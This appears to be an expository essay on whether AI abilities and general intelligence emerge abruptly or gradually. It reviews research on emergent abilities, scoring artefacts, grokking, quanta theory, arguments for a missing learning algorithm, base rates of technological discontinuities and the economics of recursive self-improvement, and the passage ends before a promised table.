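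The size at which an ability appears also depends on how the developers trained the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but others soon made it work at 11 billion.

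### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that the test gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If the errors are independent of one another, the expected score is

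score = pᴸ.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of 10 | Ten-token answers entirely right | Hundred-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 37% |

The number of correct tokens in a ten-token answer rises by less than a quarter, while the share of perfect answers rises eightfold. The addition figures may partly reflect this effect. If the answers had three digits and errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean the models got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the digits right. That would be a fairly steady rise, given that the second model is about twice as large as the first and the third is 13 times as large as the second.

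Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. When they gave points only for perfect answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many changes each answer needed to be correct, scores improved smoothly with model size.

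Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that a short test can hide a weak ability. A model that gets each token of a ten-token answer right half the time gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 91 per cent of the time. When they generated more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model usually gets a point if it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.53 on a question with two options, the score stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They could also make image networks seem to acquire an ability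 suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that a model's loss on the correct answers improved at sizes where its score had not yet moved. But they could not use the loss to predict the size at which the score would start to rise. They also thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because emergent abilities also appeared on many classification tasks, where a model only has to pick one of several given answers. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the reply from Schaeffer's team did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

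### Many real tasks are all-or-nothing

The formula also applies to work. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps to fix a fault in a program, and one wrong step ruins the result. At 90 per cent reliability per step, it finishes about a third of the jobs, and somebody has to check every job. At 99 per cent, it finishes nine out of ten. A smooth improvement in each step has made the whole task workable, but a score that gives credit for each correct step would not measure what matters to the user.

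*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that, for general abilities, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict that result from a smoother measure. It adds that researchers may find the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. These are serious objections to the claim that emergent abilities were predictable all along, but not to the claim that something underneath them was improving steadily.

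But how sudden is the change in a ten-step task? When the error rate per step, ε, is small, the formula is close to

success = exp(−L × ε).

Suppose that ε, the chance of error at each step, halves with every tenfold increase in compute, starting from 20 per cent. Success on a ten-step task then rises from 11 per cent to 35, 60, 78 and 88 per cent over four tenfold increases. This curve has no sharp threshold, since even at its steepest point 10 per cent more compute adds only about one percentage point.

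Longer tasks become workable later, but no more abruptly. A 100-step task needs an error rate ten times lower than a 10-step task to reach the same success rate, and at this pace that takes about 3.3 more tenfold increases in compute. Its curve has almost the same shape but lies further to the right. So someone who tests only 100-step tasks will see no success for a long time and then a surprising rise, which they could have anticipated by also testing tasks of 5, 10 and 20 steps.

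The steps of real tasks aren't independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the same of tokens. An agent that notices a mistake can try again. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 10 per cent, notices half of its mistakes, and retries those steps once. Its error rate falls to 5.5 per cent, and its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35 to 57 per cent. This skill would raise scores on long tasks in every subject, much as executive processes do in process overlap theory.

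All-or-nothing scoring can also affect training itself. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward an LLM only for a correct final result. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, a thousand attempts give it about one success to learn from. At 80 per cent per step, they give it about 107. Reinforcement learning should therefore do little for a weak model and become effective over a fairly narrow range of improvement in per-step accuracy. Developers can soften this effect by rewarding partial progress or by starting with shorter problems.

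New ways of using a finished model can also cause jumps, because a better harness or prompt may reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a developer chooses when to apply such a method. The developer can therefore test the result before release, unless customers discover the method first.

### Abilities that wait for a lower loss

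Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in ability that the scoring rule could not explain. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted the scores against the loss on the training text rather than against model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

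On eight tasks, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of school maths problems), models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, below which scores on all four climbed. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 11 per cent (e⁻²·²).

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with smooth measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option, which also stayed flat until the loss reached the same point. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear in LaMDA. For a question with four options, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each option 25 per cent scores

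(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75.

On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one chosen at random gets a Brier score of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. It can halve that to 0.75 by spreading its confidence evenly across the options, without learning to answer any questions. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the Brier score improved while the loss was above 2.2 but was still no better than 0.75, so a smooth curve can be as misleading as a jump about how a model's abilities grow.

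This is good evidence that scoring rules don't explain everything. But once the scores started to rise, they climbed gradually rather than jumping. Du and colleagues also did not rescore the maths problems, so Schaeffer's explanation may still apply to those results. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they say there is no guarantee of further turning points in larger models.

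*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the way answers are scored explains some reported jumps. But researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour come from a real change in the mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests how to test a claim of emergence. The jump should remain when researchers change the scoring rule or the prompt, and when they separate easy questions from hard ones. They should also be able to find a mechanism behind it.

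### The luck of the training run

Most graphs of emergent abilities have one model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks at each size that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

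At many sizes, some networks had learned to add longer numbers, others had failed, and few were in between. As the networks got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one network at each size could get a smooth line or a sudden jump, depending on luck. This split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a smooth measure of loss, so each network really had either learned the skill or not.

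There was also a minimum depth, since networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. When the researchers varied the depth, successful networks first appeared at three layers. Most networks succeeded only well above this threshold, so the point where a graph of single runs turns upwards may be a poor estimate of the size that a skill requires.

The researchers found the same pattern in LLMs from the Qwen2.5 family. They made 80 copies of a model with 500 million parameters, gave each a different random final layer, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all answered at least about 25 per cent of the questions correctly. With a model three times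 as large, 10 per cent was enough for every copy.

A score near zero on a test with four options is worse than guessing. These copies were failing to answer in the right form, so the jump mainly reflects learning how a multiple-choice test works. The turning point that Du and colleagues found on the exams may partly have the same cause, but that can't explain the one they found on the maths problems, which aren't multiple-choice.

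A developer who trains one flagship model at a time sees only one network of each size. Even if the chance of learning a skill rises smoothly with compute, one model may lack the skill and the next may have it. However, the experiments with resampled LLMs used small models, and the larger of the two was already more consistent.

### Sudden changes inside one network

Some of the clearest sudden changes happen while a single network is training. Researchers discovered one of these, called grokking, in small networks that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. They trained a network on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but did no better than chance on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. After many more passes through the same sums, its score on the unseen ones rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

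Hong and Hong (2025) report in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that researchers who looked inside such networks found that the circuits that compute the answers had been forming long before the sudden rise, while the test score was still flat. Other researchers have modelled grokking as a competition between memorising and using the rule, in which the rule eventually becomes the more stable solution.

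Grokking depends on training a network repeatedly on the same few examples. An LLM usually trains on each passage only once or a few times, so it is unlikely to memorise its whole training text and then suddenly generalise from it. Du and colleagues suggest that grokking could still happen with particular patterns in the text, such as addition.

Induction heads are a better example for LLMs. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" comes up again, the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely, even if the name never appeared in training. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Catherine Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in LLMs of different sizes and saw them form in a distinct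 step during training.

This general-purpose skill does arrive abruptly, and copying a pattern from earlier in the text helps with almost any subject. It also helps a model use examples in its prompt. In 2024 Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that most supposedly emergent abilities come from larger models getting better at using such examples, combined with what they remember and their knowledge of language. If so, many separate jumps could have one gradual cause. But induction heads are simple and form early in training, even in small models, so they don't show that models larger than today's will make a similar jump.

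Hong and Hong looked for a sudden change in a small transformer, the design that nearly all LLMs use. It had 3.6 million parameters, and they trained it to imitate Shakespeare one letter at a time. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words and how varied they were. At one point early in training, the output changed from fragments to recognisable words and several of their measures shifted together, although there was no unusual change in the loss.

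The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single small experiment, and counting real words is an all-or-nothing measure. If the network gets each letter right 70 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent of its five-letter words will be correct. At 90 per cent, about 59 per cent will be. Some of the transition may therefore come from the kind of scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

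### Smooth totals made of abrupt parts

If networks do learn some things suddenly, it needs explaining why the total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge consists of many small indivisible skills, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and training picks them up roughly in order of usefulness. If quantum number k is useful in a share of cases proportional to

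1 / k^(α + 1),

then after a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to 1 / n^α. A graph of that loss looks smooth because each new quantum contributes so little to it.

If α = 1, the thousandth quantum is useful in about one prediction in 1.6 million, and learning it reduces the remaining loss by about 0.1 per cent. That change is too small to notice in the total loss, but one model will fail a question that depends on that quantum and the next larger one will answer it correctly.

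Michaud and colleagues built a test case with 500 puzzles. Each gave a network a string of zeros and ones and asked whether the number of ones in three particular places was odd or even. Some puzzles were much more common in the training data than others. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly from the most common to the least. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

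The results for real language fit the theory less neatly. The researchers measured how well models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters predicted about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts, but more often it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many quanta, as a person's height depends on many genes. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because smooth and abrupt curves would then fit it equally well.

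The theory implies that if a single "core of intelligence" helped with most kinds of text, networks should learn it early in training, because it would be among the most useful skills. It could still come late if it took up far more of the network than other skills, or if the network had to learn many other skills first. The basic model leaves out both possibilities because it treats all quanta as equally large and independent.

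Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the same puzzle of large changes in ability alongside small changes in loss. They use a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. With 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens the loss is 2.11. With ten times as much of both it is 1.86, only 12 per cent lower. But the part that a model can remove falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the model has lost half of its avoidable errors.

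Many of those avoidable errors are failures of understanding. Arora and Goyal use a well-known sentence in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Grammatically, "they" could be either group, but a reader knows it means the councillors. A model that can't identify the right group will make worse predictions about the text that follows, so lowering the loss tends to remove this kind of confusion.

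Their theory assumes that each piece of text draws on several randomly chosen skills, and that a reader needs all of them to understand it. From this and the scaling law, they derive that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Most combinations cannot have appeared in training, because ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than the number of tokens in the scaling-law example. A model that handles even a tenth of these groups must therefore be able to combine skills in new ways.

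This can be reconciled with the formula pᴸ, in which performance on a task with many parts lags far behind performance on each part, because the two count errors differently. In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model that misunderstands a text is marked wrong on every skill the text requires, so the score for a single skill already includes the difficulty of combining it with others. In the ten-step task, each step has its own chance of failure, and the chances of success multiply. A model could therefore understand texts that combine unfamiliar skills and still fail at most long tasks.

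Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and datasets grow. In their theory, a single network that learns from varied text gets most combinations of skills without further training, whereas Bansal and colleagues, who joined separate models, had to train them on examples of the combined skill. But Arora and Goyal's theory takes the scaling law as given and doesn't explain how training produces the skills. It also assumes that texts combine skills at random, and a new scientific problem may need a combination found in hardly any text.

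### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides of the dispute use the wrong idea of emergence. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised in a way that allows a much simpler description. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. This change in organisation can be gradual, and an abrupt change is not necessarily emergent. A program missing its last component may do nothing, then work perfectly once somebody adds it.

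On this view, researchers can show emergence in an LLM only by looking inside it and finding compact representations that produce its abilities. Krakauer and colleagues accept that there is some evidence of this kind, such as a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and formed an internal representation of the board. They consider the evidence incomplete, partly because another study found that this representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

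Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to do more with less, through a few compact ideas that people can adapt by analogy. For example, a physicist can take from gravity the idea that a force weakens with the square of the distance, and apply it to electricity. A calculator is extremely capable, but it can't use what it does in one field to solve a problem in another. They think LLMs at best have emergent capabilities, because developers have trained enormous networks to do well on one test after another.

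If they are right, even a smooth rise across hundreds of tests would not show that general intelligence was getting closer. Their point about tests is good, because training data may contain similar questions. But their definition includes efficiency, which general intelligence does not require if it means solving new problems in many domains. A system that solved unfamiliar problems inefficiently could still do much of the work that people do. The calculator comparison also fits LLMs less well than it did, since Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could use one representation of a country to answer questions about its capital, language and continent.

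Their best evidence for a difference comes from an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols. With enough trial and error, both formed a pattern of brain activity that reflected which set applied. People could also form it within minutes when somebody explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in an LLM. Instructions do change an LLM's behaviour, and researchers could use tools like the Jacobian lens to check whether they also reorganise its representations in a comparable way.

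## Is there a missing ingredient that would make general intelligence arrive abruptly?

Scaling experiments show what happens when developers make the same kind of network larger. They can't show what would happen if somebody built a different kind. The people who most firmly expect a jump think general intelligence requires a different kind of network. Some of them hold that a mind either has generality or lacks it. Others think the human brain runs a far better learning algorithm than today's AI systems use, and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

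### Generality as a yes-or-no property

A widely discussed 2023 essay on an online forum argues that general intelligence is all-or-nothing. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, another important ability that a system either has or lacks. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A laptop is Turing-complete and a pocket calculator isn't, and making the calculator a thousand times faster wouldn't change that.

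1. People can form a concept of almost anything, and they build new concepts out of old ones. Thousands of traders become a market, and a long run of chess moves becomes a strategy.
2. New concepts follow rules of their own. Knowing how atoms behave tells you little about how to catch a ball.
3. A mind therefore needs more than the ability to form concepts. It also needs a way of planning that works with any concept it may form, including ones it has never used.
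4. A mind either has such a planner or it doesn't. Without one, it has to learn by trial and error what each new concept is good for.

Suppose you forgot everything about tic-tac-toe, then were told the rules and had an hour to think before playing an opponent that moves at random. You would soon notice that the centre square lies on four lines and a corner on only three, and you would win most of your games without any practice. The essay expresses doubt that other animals can do anything like this, since an animal learns that a new fruit is good by eating it.

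The author thinks LLMs are in the animals' position, despite their enormous crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills). If you tell an LLM that a made-up string of letters stands for −1, it can use the string in a sum. The author attributes this to a template for equations, learned in training, with an empty slot for the variable's name. Larger templates would cover board games or a novelist's style. On this view, the finished model only fills in templates that training has built, so it has no fluid intelligence at all.

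A newly formed planner might control little of the system around it, so the author doesn't expect its effects to appear instantly. Modern humans, for example, lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time before they built cities. But an LLM already has a vast store of skills for a planner to use, so the jump could happen within a single training run. Tests might give no warning, because a system with a weak planner would behave much like a system with none.

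### A very low bar

Readers of the essay objected to the comparison with Turing-completeness because even a computer with a single type of instruction can be Turing-complete. General-purpose computers have had this property for decades, and programmers have combined them with many planning methods without producing a general intelligence. Theorists have also defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that plans by considering every computable model of its surroundings, but practical approximations of it have brought far smaller gains than other improvements.

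The essay's author replied that Turing-completeness is only a precondition for the planner. But a fully general planner is also easy to write if nobody minds how long it takes. Imagine a program that reads the rules of any two-player board game and tries every possible continuation. It needs no experience of the game. In tic-tac-toe, the players can fill the board in at most

9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 362,880

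orders, so the program plays perfectly within a second. Chess has something like 10¹²⁰ possible games. At a billion games a second, the same program would need 10¹¹¹ seconds to choose its first move, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The program is general in the essay's sense and useless at chess. A strong player differs from it in knowing which moves deserve attention, and players can have more or less of that knowledge.

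This weakens step 4. The ability to plan with any concept may be all-or-nothing, but the quality of the planning comes in degrees, and users notice only the quality. The author replies that a good general planner is worth having only once a mind has a complicated model of the world, which explains why small networks never learned one. That is plausible, but the threshold then depends on how much a system already knows, which increases gradually.

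One reader preferred something close to the cultural explanation that Cannell and Pope favour, since animals also remember, experiment and form abstractions. The essay's author answered that language would be useless to a mind that couldn't plan with the concepts it received, so a species can't have language without this kind of planning, or the planning without language. If so, studying other animals couldn't separate the two explanations, because none would have language without the ability to plan.

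Several readers thought it strange to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence. One predicted that good tests would find modest fluid intelligence in LLMs and that it would rise continuously. Woolgar's team found that patients with more damage to the brain's multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence, which supports the idea that it comes in degrees. A defender of the essay could reply that these patients still have a general planner and have only lost some of the working memory it uses.

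Another reader suggested a compromise. Suppose each useful idea leads on average to r further ideas, which lead to others in turn. One idea then produces 1 / (1 − r) ideas in total, counting itself, which is the same formula as for the average length of a chain of people who copy a skill. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1. A mind like this would have a real threshold, but its abilities would improve a great deal, and at an increasing rate, before it got there. By contrast, the essay predicts that systems just below the threshold will show little sign of it.

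### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes thinks the missing ingredient is the way the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he starts from the hypothesis that nearly the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, and takes the human brain as proof that such an algorithm can produce general intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the cortex's layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, a simulation based on it could see, talk and found companies, but existing simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that at least one important idea about learning is still undiscovered.

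Byrnes is most impressed by how little preparation people need for new kinds of work. The world's eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can do so. Someone who picks up the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves within hours. By contrast, Byrnes expects that developers teaching an LLM to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for practice, neither of which a human owner needs.

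Byrnes also thinks LLMs will reach a ceiling because they get most of their ability from imitating text that people wrote. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but an LLM trained on text without grammar would not. A reader pointed to a 2017 experiment in which networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world invented signals with clear meanings. Byrnes replied that those networks did not learn by imitation, so they have almost nothing to do with LLMs. That answers the reader, but it also means Byrnes concedes that some artificial networks can invent a simple language.

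Byrnes then guesses how little the new kind of AI would need.

- **Hardware.** He expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to run it at human level and speed, and even to train it. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be 2 × 10²², a fifteenth of the lowest estimate above for thirty years of a human brain. Ten data-centre chips doing 10¹⁵ operations a second each would finish in about 23 days.
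- **Research.** Once the new AI does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, he expects it to need at most 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.
- **Time.** He thinks this last stage would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if one training run passes both points.

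He expects all this to happen, probably between 2030 and 2050. It would not require AI to improve itself, because the last stage would be easy for human researchers.

Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. The comparison is reasonable for a system that does not imitate people, since human performance would not limit it. But a program can practise board games without limit and get an exact score for every attempt, and neither is possible when founding a company.

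### Would it come all at once?

Christiano's best-known objection to this kind of scenario is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that might have an elegant proof, though nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize. This shows that a simple idea can be hard to find. It is weaker evidence about what happens when researchers get close, because an incomplete version of a good learning algorithm might already be useful, while an incomplete proof leaves the hypothesis unproved.

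Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to build a weaker version of any new method first and to combine it with LLMs, so that it joins the existing trend. He also expects the method to work first on a very large computing cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he thinks, somebody would have used far more hardware to train a system that automated much of AI research.

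Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Go programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to beyond the best. From the results of AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that a program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. That gap is small for a developer who starts with one graphics card and owns a data centre, but large for one already using the whole data centre. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how efficient the first working version would be.

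Assuming that nobody is deliberately holding back, he gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent that one will come before extreme superintelligence. He is also not certain that LLMs are enough. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks it about 65 per cent likely that LLMs were the main route.

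Another reader objected that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless, so the human brain probably combines many separate innovations. If there were twenty, researchers who had found a few of them might already have a crude AGI and still have a lot of work to do. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece. Byrnes answered that a brain-like system would do nothing that LLMs can't already do until it was almost complete. The copying argument is good, but it applies only if researchers reproduce the brain's design part by part. Researchers who build their own design and test it as they go would progress step by step, as evolution did.

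A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia doubted that the cortex is the missing part. The reader thought that the cortex and LLMs do roughly the same kind of thing, building a huge predictive model of the world, and that LLMs mainly lack a counterpart to the structures beneath the cortex. AGI would then be an LLM with some additions, and would arrive more gradually. Byrnes, replying to a similar suggestion, said that AI researchers already know about the brain's other methods, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. The case that Suzuki's team makes for the brain's deeper loops gives the reader's view some support, but it is unproven.

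Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, which perform about as well but not clearly better. One reader inferred that the design matters less than the amount of data and compute, so there may be no hidden algorithm to find. Another pointed out that these designs might share a limit, because they all learn mainly by predicting text and all use back-propagation, which the brain probably doesn't. The results suggest that changing a network's layout while keeping the same training method is unlikely to produce a jump. Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different way of learning, which these designs don't test.

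Even prominent advocates of sharp thresholds treat them as uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they call threshold effects their best guess, but "ultimately just a guess". They say their warning doesn't depend on this guess, because an AI only slightly more capable than people could already be extremely dangerous.

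### How often do technologies jump?

One way to assess such a guess is to look at how often progress in other technologies has jumped. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports a search for jumps in 37 technological trends. She measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equalled. For example, if the top speed of some type of vehicle had been rising by 2 kilometres an hour each year and a new model added 50 at once, the jump would equal 25 years of progress.

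Ten events each produced more progress than a century at the old rate would have. Five others each produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much. The atomic bomb is the most familiar example of a huge jump. The first one released over three thousand times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. It also depended on a threshold, because a nuclear chain reaction either dies out or grows.

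AI Impacts (2015), the research project that ran the search, picked trends that it thought might contain large jumps, so its figure of ten in 37 is at best a loose upper limit on how common they are. An online post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, lists 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. It assumes that a third of these would pass a test as strict as Grace's, which gives an estimate of 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and suggests that even this may be too high.

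The answer also depends on what you measure. When a better product replaces a worse one, use of the new product rises suddenly, but what people wanted it for may improve quite steadily. The arrival of oil heating would look like a jump in the use of oil, but much less like a jump in how warm people could keep their homes, because people had long been working on home heating and had already made most of the easy improvements. Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow smoothly for the same reason.

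AI Impacts concludes that, for a technology we know nothing special about, the chance of a particular large jump is quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI is a special case "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems fair. A base rate of a few per cent is a good reason to doubt a jump predicted only by analogy, but Byrnes proposes a specific mechanism, and someone convinced by his account of the cortex should give the base rate little weight. Greenblatt's estimates of 10 and 20 per cent are somewhat above the base rate, as you would expect from someone who takes the mechanism seriously without believing it.

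### When AI does the research

Progress could also speed up sharply without any threshold inside a mind, if AI systems did more of the research that improves AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but use the term for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more narrowly whether AI systems could keep speeding up progress in AI even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

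The main feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more of the research, and more research leads to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the three links:

strength = a × b × c,

where a is how much algorithms improve in return for research effort, b is how much research effort rises with capability, and c is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Below 1, the effect fades.

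Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. They estimate that a is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They take b to be about 0.09 and c to be 6.5.

1. Researchers find an improvement that makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.
2. Models gain 0.065 points on the index.
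3. Each point makes AI research about 9 per cent more productive, so research effort rises by 0.065 × 9, or about 0.59 per cent.
4. But improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, so researchers need 1 per cent more effort just to keep up the old rate of progress.

The loop returns 0.59 per cent, and it would have to return 1 per cent to sustain an acceleration on its own. For that, each point on the index would need to make research about 15 per cent more productive, and the estimate is 9 per cent. That estimate is an average since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

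Feedback weaker than 1 still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.59, the sum 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² and so on is about 2.4, so if staff and compute keep growing as before, progress would eventually be about 2.4 times as fast as without feedback. At a strength of 0.9, it would be ten times as fast. A strength of 1 is a real threshold for the whole research system rather than for any one model, but progress would already be very fast before the system reached it.

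In METR (2026), a note from the non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two members of the team call their calibration "very loose". Small changes to the inputs reverse the calculation's result. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which includes every stage of development, has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, *a* would be about 2.1, and the loop would need about 7 per cent per point, less than the 9 per cent they estimate. But the correction would be smaller if effort also grew faster in those years.

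A different method suggests the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues also show that b should equal the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI models as researchers, multiplied by a quality factor. They derive values of 0.15 to 0.3 for this factor. At 0.3, the share would have to reach about half the budget before the loop sustained itself. At 0.15, the loop could never sustain itself with a at 1. Companies don't publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, which would suggest that 9 per cent is too high, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

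A loop that passes 1 may later fall back below it. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that stage 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Further gains in that stage achieve almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this and other kinds of friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less sceptical in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, because they include a further loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in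 other sectors led to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become superb at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, yet hardly improve at managing a hospital. The easily checked tasks are the ones that drive the self-improvement loop, so AI research could speed up while general intelligence still arrived gradually, or not at all. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two reasons why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the loop has become self-amplifying: self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without it.

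### What each view predicts

These views are easier to test when their holders say what they expect to happen. The table lists the observations that would distinguish between them.

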